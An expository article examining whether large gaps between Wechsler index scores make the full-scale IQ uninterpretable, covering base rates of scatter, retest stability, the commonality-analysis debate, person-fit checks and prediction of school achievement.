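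The corrected formula is still approximate. Gaps can't fall below zero but can be very large, so their distribution has a long upper tail. In the four-index model, about 8% of people exceed the mean plus 1.5 standard deviations, rather than 6.7%. More importantly, there is no mathematical reason to use 6.7% as the cutoff. Pezzuti notes that Sattler calls a difference rare if fewer than 15% of people have it, while Weiss and colleagues use 10%. The new threshold measures rarity better, but withholding a score because a gap is rare still needs a separate justification.

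### Gaps between subtests in the WISC-V

The WISC-V complicates the correction because its full-scale IQ comes from seven subtests, and some indexes contribute only one of them. In *Analysis of the rarity of differences in FSIQ in the Italian sample*, Mandolesi, Vezzani and colleagues therefore defined the gap as the highest minus the lowest of those seven scores. They calculated it for all 1,410 children in the Italian norm sample and reported, for each size of gap, the share of children with a gap at least that large (the base rate).

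| Gap between highest and lowest of the seven subtests | Share of children with at least this gap |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 83% |
| 7 points | 50% |
| 8 points | 33% |
| 9 points | 19% |
| 10 points | 10% |
| 11 points | 6% |
| 12 points | 2% |

The old 5-point cutoff for subtest gaps would have flagged five in six children on these seven subtests. The average gap was 6.65 points with a standard deviation of 2.22, which puts the corrected threshold at 10. Mandolesi and colleagues call only gaps greater than 10 rare, and about 6% of children have one. The size of the gap did not vary significantly with age, the mother's education or the child's IQ, so one threshold can serve the whole sample. The Italian adult test, by contrast, requires different thresholds for older and younger groups.

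Mandolesi and colleagues do not consider the total a cohesive summary of a child's abilities when the gap between the part scores is rare. But they write that nobody should ever call the full-scale IQ uninterpretable, because they think it predicts outcomes equally well when the parts are far apart. They keep the calculation from the 23-point rule but reject its conclusion, and they treat a rare gap as a reason to look closely at the subtests as well as the total.

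### Base rates in other samples

Published base rates vary widely, partly because researchers define a gap differently. Carroll, Odland and colleagues (2011), in *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population*, simulated WAIS-IV profiles from the correlations in the norm sample and counted differences between any two indexes. They found a gap of 15 points in 49% of profiles, 20 points in 35% and 25 points in 16%.

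These simulated shares may be too low. They are lower than the equal-correlation model gives for *r* = 0.5 and similar to what it gives for correlations of about 0.7, but the WAIS-IV indexes are probably less closely related than that. Orsini's count from actual norm samples is also higher, with about half of people at 23 points or more. Even if the simulated shares are correct, between 16% and 35% of ordinary adults would fail the 23-point rule.

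Other researchers call a profile uneven if any two scores differ by more than measurement error would explain, which is a much easier criterion to meet. *Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile* (Takeda, Nakashima and Tsuji, 2020) compared WAIS-III scores from 50 Japanese adults with ADHD and 40 without it. At least one pair of indexes differed significantly at the 5% level in 48 of the adults with ADHD and 36 of those without it. The comparison group was a small convenience sample, but its result is close to the model's prediction that about 82% of people would have a gap of 13 points or more among four indexes. An uneven profile in this sense can't help much with diagnosing ADHD.

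A clinician can also compare each index with the person's own average, as Grégoire (2005) recommends in *Analysis of the WAIS-III Index score scatter*. Person B's indexes average 105, so verbal comprehension is 25 points above B's average and processing speed is 22 below it. Four indexes require four such comparisons, rather than the six needed to compare every pair, and the results show directly which abilities stand out. Uneven profiles are still common by this method. When Carroll and colleagues compared each subtest with the average of the person's subtests, 78% of their simulated profiles had at least one subtest three points below that average, and 25% had at least one five points below.

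| Sample | Definition of a gap | Share with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated WAIS-IV norm sample (Carroll and colleagues) | At least 20 points between any two indexes | 35% |
| Simulated WAIS-IV norm sample (Carroll and colleagues) | At least 25 points between any two indexes | 16% |
| 40 adults without ADHD (Takeda and colleagues) | Any two indexes significantly different at the 5% level | 90% |
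| 50 adults with ADHD (Takeda and colleagues) | Any two indexes significantly different at the 5% level | 96% |
| 1,211 people referred to a university clinic (Slaughter) | Significant variability among WAIS-IV indexes | 51% |

Clinical patients show somewhat more scatter than norm samples do, but the difference seems modest. In *Relative Subtest Scatter on the WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample*, Gontkovsky, Kreiner and colleagues (2021) examined the ten core subtest scores of 638 patients, most with neurological, psychiatric or developmental disorders. They judged the difference from the norm sample to be of little use in interpreting individual cases. People with higher top scores also tended to have more scatter, partly because scatter was measured as the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

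### Retests after months and years

A gap that affects a child's schooling should last beyond the day of the test. The reliabilities used so far mostly reflect how consistently a person answers within one sitting, so psychologists have to test the same people again to find out whether a gap lasts. The same formula gives the expected stability of a gap when retest correlations replace the reliabilities. If two indexes each correlate at 0.80 with their own later scores and at 0.50 with each other, the difference between them has a stability of only 0.60.

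*Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores* (Breit, Scherrer and Preckel, 2021) gives a version of this formula for a whole profile, using the average retest correlation and the average correlation between the scores. It cites a guideline by Lienert and Raatz that a result of at least 0.5 is enough to interpret a profile. Other researchers recommend a stricter standard of 0.80 or even 0.90 for single scores used in decisions about individuals.

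The most direct evidence about the WISC-V, the current children's test, comes from 225 children and adolescents who took it twice at an outpatient neuropsychology clinic, on average 2.6 years apart. Average scores barely changed. Retest correlations were above 0.80 for full-scale IQ, verbal comprehension and visual spatial ability, lower for the other three indexes, and averaged 0.66 for the subtests. Differences within a child's profile were much less stable, with retest correlations averaging 0.36 for composite scores and 0.26 for subtests.

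The formula helps explain how this can happen even when neither index is especially unstable. If two indexes correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.68 with their own later scores, the difference between them has a stability of 0.36. If that figure applied to the gap between person B's verbal comprehension and processing speed, the 47 points would shrink to about 17 on average at a second testing. Measurement error within one sitting would by itself reduce the gap only to about 38.

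Unusual profiles also seldom recurred. The researchers classified children's score differences and scatter as rare or not at each testing, then measured how well the classifications agreed. They used kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.49.

Breit and colleagues caution that kappa can be unreasonably low when one category is much more common than the others, as it is here, where most children's scatter is not unusual. Converting kappa to a recurrence rate partly avoids this problem. Suppose 10% of children have unusual scatter at each testing. A kappa of 0.03 would then mean that about 13% of the children with unusual scatter the first time have it again, hardly more than the 10% expected by chance. Even at 0.49, the highest kappa in the study, only about 54% would.

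Practice may explain some of the change. In Breit and colleagues' data, 114 students in a gifted program at a German school took another intelligence test twice in six months. Their average processing speed score rose by 10.3 points and their average reasoning score by 5.6. If a student began with reasoning 23 points above speed, these average gains alone would narrow the gap to about 18. The student would fail the 23-point rule the first time and pass it the second without any unusual change in ability.

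The full-scale IQ is much more stable. *Long-Term Stability of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (Canivez and Watkins, 1998) covers 667 students from 33 American states whom schools had evaluated twice for special education. Their WISC-III full-scale IQs on the two tests, taken an average of 2.87 years apart, correlated at 0.91, and their Verbal and Performance IQs each correlated at 0.87. Autistic children aged 11 and over who took the WISC-IV twice also had stable full-scale and index scores, except for processing speed, but the differences among their indexes were less stable.

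This is a problem for the 23-point rule, because a clinician who follows it discards the most stable score in the battery over a gap that may not be there in three years. The clinician then reports index scores instead, some of which are less stable. If a child's processing speed score was low because of a poor night's sleep, the full-scale IQ dilutes the effect across seven subtests, while a report that focuses on separate abilities can present the low score as a weakness that needs explaining.

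### What the rule's defenders can answer

Supporters of the rule could give up the claim that a 23-point gap is rare, because Person B's total of 106 describes B's verbal ability badly whether one person in 15 has such a profile or one in two. This is a good reason to report the index scores next to the total, even for people with modest gaps, but it doesn't explain why the cutoff should be 23 points instead of 15 or 35. To justify withholding the total, supporters would need evidence that it measures ability less well, or predicts less, for people with gaps above the cutoff than for people below it.

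They could also say that unstable gaps were real when the clinician measured them. Children at a neuropsychology clinic may recover from an injury, start medication or fall further behind between tests, and a low retest correlation doesn't show whether scores changed for these reasons or because of measurement error. A gap may therefore be a sound basis for giving a child more time in this term's exams, but a weaker one for choosing a school. Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow argued in 1977 that long-term advice on teaching has to rest on abilities likely to stay stable for months, if not years.

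Very large gaps should last better than borderline ones. Suppose that measurement error is the only source of change and that the difference between two indexes has a reliability of 0.80. If a person's two indexes are 23 points apart, there is about a 30% chance that they will be at least 23 points apart, in the same direction, at a second testing. For person B, whose gap is 47 points, that chance is about 95%. Both chances would be lower over several years, but anyone who wants to keep a rule of this type still has reason to set the threshold nearer 38 points than 23.

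Besides giving tests, clinicians usually talk to teachers and parents, read school records and watch the person work. Carroll and colleagues recommend deciding which comparisons to make before looking at the profile. If a teacher has reported that a child understands lessons well but never finishes written work, the clinician can compare verbal comprehension with processing speed and ignore the other pairs. If the indexes correlate at 0.5, only about 6% of children would have a gap of at least 23 points in the expected direction, while 42% would have a gap that large somewhere among four indexes. A gap in the chosen comparison is therefore much better evidence of a particular weakness, although it still doesn't show that the full-scale IQ is wrong.

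## Whether the full-scale IQ measures the same thing in an uneven profile

The main evidence that a gap makes the full-scale IQ wrong comes from a study of ordinary American schoolchildren. *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles* (Fiorello, Hale and colleagues, 2002) concluded that the total reflects general intelligence in children with flat profiles but is a mixture of separate abilities in everyone else. If that is right, 106 means different things for persons A and B. But the way the study sorted the children would produce much the same result even if the total measured general ability equally well in both groups.

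### The study of flat and uneven profiles

Fiorello and colleagues studied 873 children aged 6 to 17 who had taken both the WISC-III and an achievement test as part of the publisher's norming. They left out children with a full-scale IQ below 80 or above 120, to exclude intellectual disability and giftedness. They called a profile variable if at least two of the four index scores differed by more than measurement error would explain, at the 5% level. By this standard, 707 children (81%) had variable profiles and 166 had flat ones. The average full-scale IQ was 100 in both groups.

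They then used commonality analysis, which divides the variance in one score into parts that other scores explain individually and parts that they explain jointly. For example, if a total is made of two equally weighted indexes that correlate at 0.5, either index alone explains 75% of the variance in the total, and the two together explain all of it. The second index therefore adds 25%, which is its unique part. The first index's unique part is also 25%, and the remaining 50% is shared. With four indexes there are 15 parts: four unique ones, ten shared by two or three indexes, and one common to all four. Fiorello and colleagues treated this last part as the general factor.

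| Group | Children | Unique to single indexes | Shared by all four indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat profiles | 166 | 9% | 64% |
| Uneven profiles | 707 | 61% | 2% |
| Learning disabilities | 47 | 58% | 3% |
| ADHD | 51 | 47% | 2% |

The two clinical groups came from separate samples in the test manual. In the uneven group, verbal comprehension alone accounted for 31% of the variance and perceptual organization (the older name for perceptual reasoning) for 27%. These two abilities made up 80% of the WISC-III total, so they were bound to account for most of the variance once the indexes had little in common.

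Fiorello and colleagues concluded that the full-scale IQ may not adequately represent general intellectual functioning in about four-fifths of typical children, and advised clinicians to rely more on the index scores. They also argued that if the full-scale score has its intended meaning only in the minority of children with flat profiles, it is "simply an ability summary" and does not necessarily reflect any underlying intelligence.

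Five years later, Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2007) repeated their analysis in *Interpreting Intelligence Test Results for Children with Disabilities*, this time with 128 children with learning disabilities, 71 with ADHD and 29 with traumatic brain injuries. According to Slaughter, the part of the WISC-IV total that all the indexes shared was 1.7%, 2.4% and 2.7% in the three groups. The researchers concluded that clinicians should interpret the individual pattern of scores for children with disabilities.

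### The replies and the rejoinder

The 2007 paper drew several replies in the same journal, *Applied Neuropsychology*. Jason Dana and Robyn Dawes objected that it did not use factor analysis, the standard way to study a test's structure, and that it excluded children with IQs below 80 or above 120. In the same issue, Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007) reported in *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability* that full-scale IQ predicted achievement regardless of scatter.

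Mark Daniel ran the factor analysis that Dana and Dawes had asked for. According to Slaughter, Daniel compared groups with flat and scattered profiles and found that the full-scale IQ remained a valid estimate of general ability in both. Joel Schneider's 2008 reply was titled "Playing statistical Ouija board with commonality analysis: Good questions, wrong assumptions."

Hale, Fiorello and colleagues answered the first replies in *Is the Demise of IQ Interpretation Justified?* (2007), which was published before the replies by Daniel and Schneider. They gave statistical and clinical arguments for interpreting the individual profile when a child has a disability or uneven scores. They also said that the field should move past academic arguments about general intelligence and make testing useful to individual children. Their advice could be good even if commonality analysis can't support it.

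One weakness of the method is that the full-scale IQ and the indexes use largely the same subtests, so the indexes will account for nearly all of the full-scale score's variance in any group. They accounted for 98% in the flat group and 97% in the uneven one. The analysis has no outside evidence about intelligence, such as school grades or another test, so it can only restate how strongly the indexes correlate with one another in each group. In the example with two equally weighted indexes, the shared part is exactly equal to their correlation.

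### How sorting people by scatter changes the correlation

Sorting people by the gap between two scores changes the correlation between those scores. Suppose two index scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5 in the population. Their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The covariance of the sum and the difference is the first score's variance minus the second's, or 1 − 1 = 0. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the sum and the difference are then independent, so the size of a person's gap gives no information about their total.

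The correlation between the two scores depends on both variances:

correlation = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

For the whole population this gives (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Selecting people by their gap leaves the variance of the sum at 3, because the sum and the difference are independent, but it greatly changes the variance of the difference.

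| Group | Share of people | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | Correlation between the scores | Correlation of sum with general factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Gap of less than 7.5 points | 38% | 3 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Gap of more than 15 points | 32% | 3 | 2.53 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 standard deviation of the difference. In a commonality analysis, the shared part of the total would be 95% in the flat group and 9% in the uneven group, even though everyone comes from the same population and took the same test.

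The last column is based on the assumption that a general factor is the only reason the two indexes correlate and that it affects both equally. The factor then has no effect on the difference between them, so selecting people by that difference can't change how well the sum reflects the factor. The correlation between the indexes falls in the uneven group because people with a large gap tend to have a specific strength in one ability and a specific weakness in the other, which lowers the correlation about as much as the general factor raises it. In the flat group, specific strengths and weaknesses tend to match, so the indexes correlate more strongly than they do in the population.

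The same reasoning with four equally weighted indexes gives results close to the published percentages. This assumes that every pair of indexes correlates at 0.5, that the sample includes only people with totals from 80 to 120, and that the flat group is the 19% with the least spread among their scores.

| Group | Unique to single indexes | Shared by all four indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat profiles, 2002 study | 9% | 64% |
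| Flat profiles, model | 10% | 57% |
| Uneven profiles, 2002 study | 61% | 2% |
| Uneven profiles, model | 58% | 3% |

The model is simpler than the real test, which weights the indexes unequally, and it sorts people by the overall spread of their scores instead of by significance tests. It still produces nearly all of the contrast between 64% and 2%, even though the total measures the same thing in both of the model's groups. If a general factor explains all the correlations, the total correlates with it at 0.81 in each group.

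Dana and Dawes's objection to the missing high and low IQs also matters. In the model, the part common to all four indexes is 25% of the total's variance across the full range of scores. Keeping only totals from 80 to 120 reduces it to 5%, even before sorting the profiles. The indexes correlate because some people score high on all of them and others score low on all of them, and the cut removes many of these people.

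This helps explain the 2007 results too, even though the researchers chose those children by diagnosis rather than scatter. In the model, correlations between 0.40 and 0.45 and the same cut on the total give a four-way part of 1.4% to 2.8%, which includes all three published figures. Clinical groups may well have slightly lower correlations than the general population. But a figure near 2% does not mean that these children have almost no general ability.

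### What the selection effect leaves open

The selection effect removes the support that commonality analysis seemed to give the variability hypothesis, but it doesn't prove the hypothesis false. The 2002 figures are about what we would expect if the full-scale score worked equally well for everyone, but they might look similar if it worked somewhat worse for some children with uneven profiles. Commonality analysis can't distinguish between these possibilities.

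The effect also doesn't show that a general factor causes the correlations. That was an assumption in the table's last column. If Thomson's theory or mutualism explains the correlations instead, sorting people by scatter would change them in the same way. Fiorello and colleagues could still be right that the total is a summary of abilities, but it would then be a summary for children with flat profiles too.

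Factor analysis of people with large scatter is more informative. In *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score*, McGill (2016) found that the general factor still accounted for the largest share of variance among children with large scatter on another battery, the Kaufman Assessment Battery for Children. Slaughter found the same for adults with uneven WAIS-IV profiles. Selecting for scatter reduces the correlations in these groups too, which tends to make a general factor look weaker, so finding one is stronger evidence than its size would suggest.

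Other researchers test for measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to the underlying abilities in the same way in two groups. They check whether the same subtests group together, then whether each subtest reflects its ability equally strongly, and then whether people with equal ability get equal subtest scores on average. Slaughter describes a 2020 dissertation by Ayoub in which the five-factor structure of the Kaufman battery held in both a scattered group and a mixed comparison group. *Construct Validity of IQ in the Presence of Scatter* (2026) also uses measurement invariance to study the question, and describes the idea that scatter makes a total noncohesive as widely taught but without empirical support.

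Comparing groups defined by something other than test scores avoids the selection problem. Becker, Maurer and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement Invariance of the WISC-V across a Clinical Sample of Children*, compared 91 children and adolescents with ADHD with 91 without it, matched on sex, age, migration background, and parental education or type of school. The same five-ability model fitted both groups, and the subtests reflected those abilities equally strongly in each. The strictest check did not fully hold, so a child with ADHD and a child without it could have the same underlying ability but different expected scores on some subtest. This calls for some caution when comparing the children's scores, but it is a much smaller problem than a total score that reflects almost no general ability.

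### A measure of one trait or a summary of several

The dispute is easier to settle if one separates two uses of composite scores. Some composites combine several measurements of a single quantity. Those measurements are supposed to agree, so gaps between them can invalidate the score. If three thermometers in a room read 19, 20 and 21 degrees, their average is a good estimate of the temperature. If they read 5, 20 and 35 degrees, at least one is probably broken or next to a heater, and the average may be far from the true temperature.

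Other composites summarize things that nobody expects to be equal. A decathlete's score combines running, jumping and throwing. If an athlete jumps superbly and throws badly, the total is less useful for guessing how far they throw a javelin, but it is still a correct record of their overall performance under the decathlon's scoring rules.

An index score is more like the thermometers, since its subtests are meant to measure the same ability. The full-scale IQ can serve either purpose. Scatter can't invalidate it as a summary of performance on the chosen subtests, although it can be a poor guide to the individual scores. In the four-index model from earlier sections, a composite of 106 predicts a verbal score of 105, with a typical error of about 9 points. Person B's actual verbal score is 130, which is 25 points above the prediction.

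Scatter could in principle make the total a poor estimate of the general factor, but the parts don't have to agree closely, because adding them averages out specific strengths and weaknesses. In the model with correlations of 0.5, the total estimates the general factor equally well for people with large and small gaps. Scatter is evidence against the estimate only if it shows that the model doesn't apply to the person being tested. For instance, after a stroke that damages language, a low verbal score may reflect the injury and be a poor measure of the person's reasoning. The medical history is much better evidence of this than the size of the gap.

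Whether a total score estimates a common trait depends on why subtest scores correlate across people. If the subtests have no common cause, the total is only a summary, even for a person with identical scores on all of them. Clinicians sometimes treat scatter itself as the sign that a score has become only a summary. Takeda and colleagues, for example, concluded that abnormal scatter among the subtests shows that the Verbal or Performance IQ summarizes diverse abilities and is not a unitary entity. They found such scatter in 35% of their adults with ADHD and 20% of those without it, which was not a significant difference.

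The full-scale IQ also measures the general factor less exactly than its reliability suggests, even when the profile is flat. In *Understanding Cognitive Heterogeneity in Children Referred to Mental Health Services*, a study of records from Turkish child psychiatry, the general factor accounted for about 81% of the variance in a total of ten Wechsler subtests. If the total's reliability is 0.97, as on the WAIS-5, about 16% of the variance comes from consistent strengths and weaknesses in particular abilities or tasks, and the remaining 3% is error. The 95% margin is about 5 points either way for the total as a record of performance on these subtests, and about 13 points as an estimate of the general factor. Person A's flat profile of 105s doesn't narrow the second margin, because A could have average general ability and be slightly better than that at each separate skill.

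In the same study, the researchers looked for distinct kinds of profile among the children. After they removed differences in overall level, the best statistical model had one group. When they forced the children into several groups, the groups overlapped heavily. Uneven profiles in this sample seem to differ from even ones only by degree, with no natural boundary where a total score might stop measuring the same thing.

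Scatter affects the estimate somewhat if some indexes are better indicators of the general factor than others. Suppose two indexes correlate with it at 0.80 and 0.625, and so correlate at 0.5 with each other. The best estimate then gives the first index a weight of 0.65 and the second a weight of 0.30, while the ordinary total weights them equally. If two people have the same total, but one has no gap and the other scores 23 points higher on the first index than on the second, the second person's expected general ability is about 4 points higher. With a gap of 47 points, it is about 8 points higher. If the gaps run the other way, the second person's expected ability is lower by the same amounts. A clinician could correct for this by weighting the indexes differently, and wouldn't have to discard the total.

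### Checking a profile against the test's own model

Since a gap between abilities is such weak evidence that a total has failed, it would help to have a more direct check on whether a person's scores make sense. Block and colleagues propose one for the WAIS-IV. It is a person-fit statistic, meaning a number that expresses how well one person's answers or scores agree with a model of how the test works. Their model has ten subtests and four correlated abilities, and they estimated it from the norm sample. The calculation has four steps:

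1. Estimate the person's four abilities from the subtests, with more weight on subtests that reflect an ability more closely.
2. Use those estimates to predict each subtest score. For Vocabulary, the prediction is 10.04 + 2.67 × verbal ability, where ability is in standard deviations from the mean. Someone two standard deviations above average should score about 15.
3. Subtract the predicted scores from the actual ones, and combine the differences into a single squared distance that allows for how much each subtest usually varies.
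4. Compare the distance with a chi-squared distribution, which gives the range of distances to expect if the model is correct. The degrees of freedom, which set its average, equal the number of subtests minus the number of abilities.

With all ten subtests there are six degrees of freedom, so the average distance should be 6, and only 5% of people should have a distance above 12.6. In the norm sample the average was 6.0, and 6.5% of people were above 12.6. The best-fitting person, whose subtest scores were nearly equal within each ability, had a distance of 0.03, and the worst-fitting person had a distance of 33.6.

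The distance depends mainly on gaps within an ability, because each subtest belongs to one ability and the first step fits each ability to its own subtests. For processing speed, the published estimates give:

contribution to the distance = (2.51 × *a* − 2.38 × *b*)² / 39.9

Here *a* is how far the Symbol Search score is from its average of about 10, and *b* is the corresponding difference for Coding. The two terms nearly cancel when both scores are equally low, so the contribution is close to zero, but they add up when one score is high and the other is low.

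One patient in Block and colleagues' clinical sample scored 15 on Symbol Search and 1 on Coding, both timed tests of simple visual tasks. These two scores add about 28.7 to the distance. The patient also scored 16 on Similarities and 6 on Information, both verbal subtests, which adds about 16.2. The total of 44.9 is far above the 5% limit, which is 6.0 here because the patient took only six subtests and there were two degrees of freedom.

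Suppose Person B scored 16, 15 and 15 on the verbal subtests, 13, 12 and 13 on perceptual reasoning, 9 and 8 on working memory, and 7 on both speed subtests. These scores roughly match B's indexes, and their distance from the model is only 0.8. Despite B's 47-point gap, more than 99% of people should fit the model less well. Now suppose B's speed scores were 12 on Symbol Search and 2 on Coding. They still add up to 14, so the index score and the full-scale IQ don't change, and the 23-point rule treats the two profiles identically. But the distance rises to about 15, above the 5% limit.

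An older statistic, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how unusual a set of scores is, given the averages and correlations in the norm sample. It increases with gaps between abilities and with very high or low scores overall. In the simplified model, only about 1.4% of people have four index scores as unusual as B's by this measure. B's profile can therefore be rare and still fit the test's model very well. The good fit suggests that each index is measuring what it should, and the rarity is a reason to describe B's strengths and weaknesses carefully.

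The same estimates give some support to the clinical rule of rejecting a single index when its subtests are 5 or more points apart. The difference between Symbol Search and Coding has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a gap of 5 is nearly two standard deviations. A gap of 23 points among the four indexes, however, is close to the average. Wide gaps between subtests of the same ability are therefore rarer and harder to explain than wide gaps between abilities.

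### An uneven mind or a faulty test session

A large distance does not by itself show its cause. The person may have been tired, distracted or unwilling to try, the examiner may have mistimed a task or added up the points incorrectly, or the person may have a real and unusual condition. Block and colleagues informally reviewed the records of patients with poor fit and found that some had score differences consistent with known brain damage. Others had inconsistent results that looked more like changing effort.

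The order of the subtests can help a clinician distinguish fatigue from a specific weakness. Examiners usually give Symbol Search seventh and Coding last, so a person who runs out of energy could do well on Symbol Search and badly on Coding. Similarities comes near the start, with Vocabulary perhaps 10 to 15 minutes later and Information another 15 to 20 minutes after that. If scores fall steadily through the session regardless of which ability is tested, fatigue is the better explanation. A second test of the doubtful ability on another day would help confirm this.

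Of the 188 clinical patients who took all ten subtests, 12.8% exceeded the 5% limit for poor fit, about twice the share in the norm sample. Among patients who took six to nine subtests, the share was 4.0% to 7.5%. Block and colleagues suggest that the patients who took the full battery may have been different, or that more subtests make a problem easier to detect. The distance could not be calculated for about a quarter of the patients who took six or seven subtests, usually because no subtests were left to estimate one of the abilities.

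Shorter testing could make such checks harder on the newest edition, the WAIS-5. Its full-scale score uses seven subtests, with only one each for working memory, processing speed and visual spatial ability. A clinician who gives only those seven can't check whether a person scores consistently within each of these three abilities, so a brief lapse during Coding would look the same as slow processing speed.

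Person fit also can't detect someone who deliberately underperforms evenly across the subtests, because the estimated abilities fall along with the scores and the distance can stay small. For this reason clinicians use performance validity tests, which check whether someone is trying. In the Test of Memory Malingering, the person sees a set of pictures, then is shown pairs and picks the picture they saw before from each pair. The task is easy enough that many people with real memory problems do well, so a low score raises doubts about effort. Since guessing would give about 50% correct, a score well below that suggests the person knew the right answers and avoided them.

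Other validity checks use the intelligence test itself. Reliable Digit Span adds the lengths of the longest digit strings that a person repeats correctly on both attempts, one forward and one backward. Clinicians commonly question the results if the sum is below 6 or 7. A person with a severe memory impairment could also score this low, so clinicians need to weigh the score with the medical history and other validity tests.

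If person B's subtests were consistent within each ability and B passed separate validity tests, a faulty session would be unlikely. The clinician could then report B's total, with its wide margin of error, as an estimate of general ability and use the index scores to describe the unevenness. If Coding were far below Symbol Search, or if B failed the validity tests, the clinician would have reason to doubt the total, the processing speed index and possibly the GAI. If the session was faulty, replacing the full-scale IQ with narrower scores from the same session wouldn't solve the problem.

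## Whether the full-scale IQ still predicts achievement when index scores diverge

School achievement is measured separately from the IQ subtests, so it can serve as a check on the full-scale score. If that score is less meaningful for people with uneven profiles, it should predict their reading, writing and mathematics less well than it does for people with even profiles. Most studies that compared the two groups found that it predicts achievement about equally well in both. Two of these studies also found that the separate index scores added more to the prediction when profiles were uneven, but this result has received much less attention.

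In ordinary samples, the full-scale score predicts achievement moderately well. Lenhard and Daseking put the average correlation between intelligence and school performance at about 0.50 to 0.60, so intelligence accounts for 25% to 36% of the variance. Standardized achievement tests can give higher figures. In a 2013 study by Canivez that Slaughter cites, the WAIS-IV full-scale score accounted for 26% to 63% of the variance on one achievement battery. The four index scores added 5 to 12 percentage points beyond the full-scale score, a gain called incremental validity.

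### What a weaker prediction would look like

Researchers usually test for an effect of scatter with an equation like this one:

achievement = *a* + *b* × FSIQ + *c* × scatter + *d* × (FSIQ × scatter)

The last term, the interaction, lets the slope for IQ depend on how uneven the profile is. For a person with a given gap, the slope is *b* + *d* × scatter. If *b* is 0.7 and *d* is −0.01, an extra IQ point goes with 0.7 points of achievement in a flat profile and only 0.4 in a profile with a gap of 30. The variability hypothesis therefore predicts a negative *d*.

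If *d* is zero and *c* is negative, the slope is the same for everyone, but people with uneven profiles achieve less than others with the same IQ, so the total overestimates their achievement. A clinician could correct for that by subtracting a few points.

Individual results can also spread more widely around the prediction while the slope and the average stay the same. Neither *c* nor *d* measures this spread. The share of variance explained falls when the spread widens, but it also falls when the slope is flatter, so a lower share alone doesn't show that each IQ point predicts a smaller difference in achievement.

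### Comparisons of matched children

Watkins, Glutting and Lei ran the interaction test in 2007, in their reply to Fiorello and colleagues. Their three samples were 412 children who took the WISC-III and an achievement test for the publisher, 460 children in special education, and 136 who took the WISC-IV and a newer achievement test. In each sample, they matched children who had a statistically significant gap in their scores with children who didn't, using full-scale IQ, age, gender and ethnicity. They also matched the special education children on type of disability, so that the effect of a difference in diagnosis wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of scatter.

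The full-scale IQ predicted reading and mathematics in all three samples, and neither scatter nor its interaction with IQ improved the prediction significantly. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that uneven scores make the full-scale IQ useless, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss of predictive power. With 206 children in each group, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.70 to 0.53. With 68 in each group, as in the smallest sample, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.36 for the same chance of detection.

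The test was also mild, because a statistically significant gap can be much smaller than 23 points. Kotz, Watkins and McDermott (2008) addressed this by looking at rare gaps as well as significant ones in scores from another battery, the Differential Ability Scales. According to Slaughter, they got the same result.

Freberg and colleagues (2008) studied students aged 6 to 13 whose schools had evaluated them twice for special education, about three years apart. The full-scale IQ from the first evaluation predicted achievement scores at the second, even in students with significant gaps between their index scores. Predicting later achievement is closer to what schools want from an IQ test, since they can measure a child's current reading directly.

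McGill studied 1,209 people from the norm sample of the Kaufman battery, all with a gap of at least 23 points. The global score had large effects on achievement, and the factor scores (the battery's equivalent of index scores) each added little. This shows that the total is useful for people with uneven profiles. Because everyone in the analysis had such a profile, it can't show whether the total is as useful for them as for others. Rowe, Kingsley and Thompson (2010), in *Predictive Ability of the General Ability Index (GAI) Versus the Full Scale*, found that the full-scale IQ and the GAI both significantly predicted achievement in 88 children tested for gifted programs. These children all had significant gaps too, so the same limit applies.

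McGill's earlier dissertation (2013) is the partial exception. In people with uneven profiles on the Woodcock-Johnson III, the total score accounted for 39% to 60% of the variance in achievement, and the factor scores added 3 to 33 percentage points. They added more as scatter increased, particularly for reading. McGill still advised clinicians not to discard the total, which is compatible with these results, but 33 points is a lot for a clinician to ignore.

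### Slaughter's 1,211 adults

Slaughter's own data come from a university clinic in the southeastern United States that assesses learning and attention disorders. The 1,211 people in the sample averaged about 22 years old, and most were college students who wanted to know whether they qualified for disability services. Of the full sample, 572 had ADHD, 506 had a learning disorder, and some had both. Slaughter applied the clinical rule exactly as the guidebooks state, which put 616 in the scattered group and 595 in the flat group.

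The general factor accounted for 52.7% of the variance in subtest scores in the flat group and 29.1% in the scattered group. As the previous section explained, sorting people by the gaps between their scores produces this kind of difference even if the test works identically for everyone. For example, Vocabulary and Coding correlated at 0.44 in the flat group and 0.08 in the scattered group. The four specific abilities together explained about 5% of the variance in the flat group. In the scattered group they explained 33%, slightly more than the general factor, although none explained more than 11.4% on its own.

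Slaughter measured achievement with four scores from the Woodcock-Johnson tests. Academic fluency combines timed reading, arithmetic and writing. Basic reading covers recognizing words and sounding out unfamiliar ones. The other two scores are for basic writing and for mathematical calculation, which includes one timed test. The errors in the table are calculated from the standard deviations Slaughter reports. About two thirds of people should fall within one typical error of the prediction.

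| Achievement score | Group | Variance explained by FSIQ | Added by the four indexes | Typical error, FSIQ alone | Typical error with indexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic fluency | Flat | 45.2% | 9.4 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Academic fluency | Scattered | 34.8% | 22.8 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Basic reading | Flat | 32.3% | 7.2 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Basic reading | Scattered | 32.0% | 13.8 | 10.4 | 9.3 |
| Basic writing | Flat | 26.1% | 12.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
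| Basic writing | Scattered | 28.5% | 20.7 | 12.1 | 10.2 |
| Math calculation | Flat | 46.8% | 5.2 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| Math calculation | Scattered | 36.8% | 16.2 | 11.9 | 10.3 |

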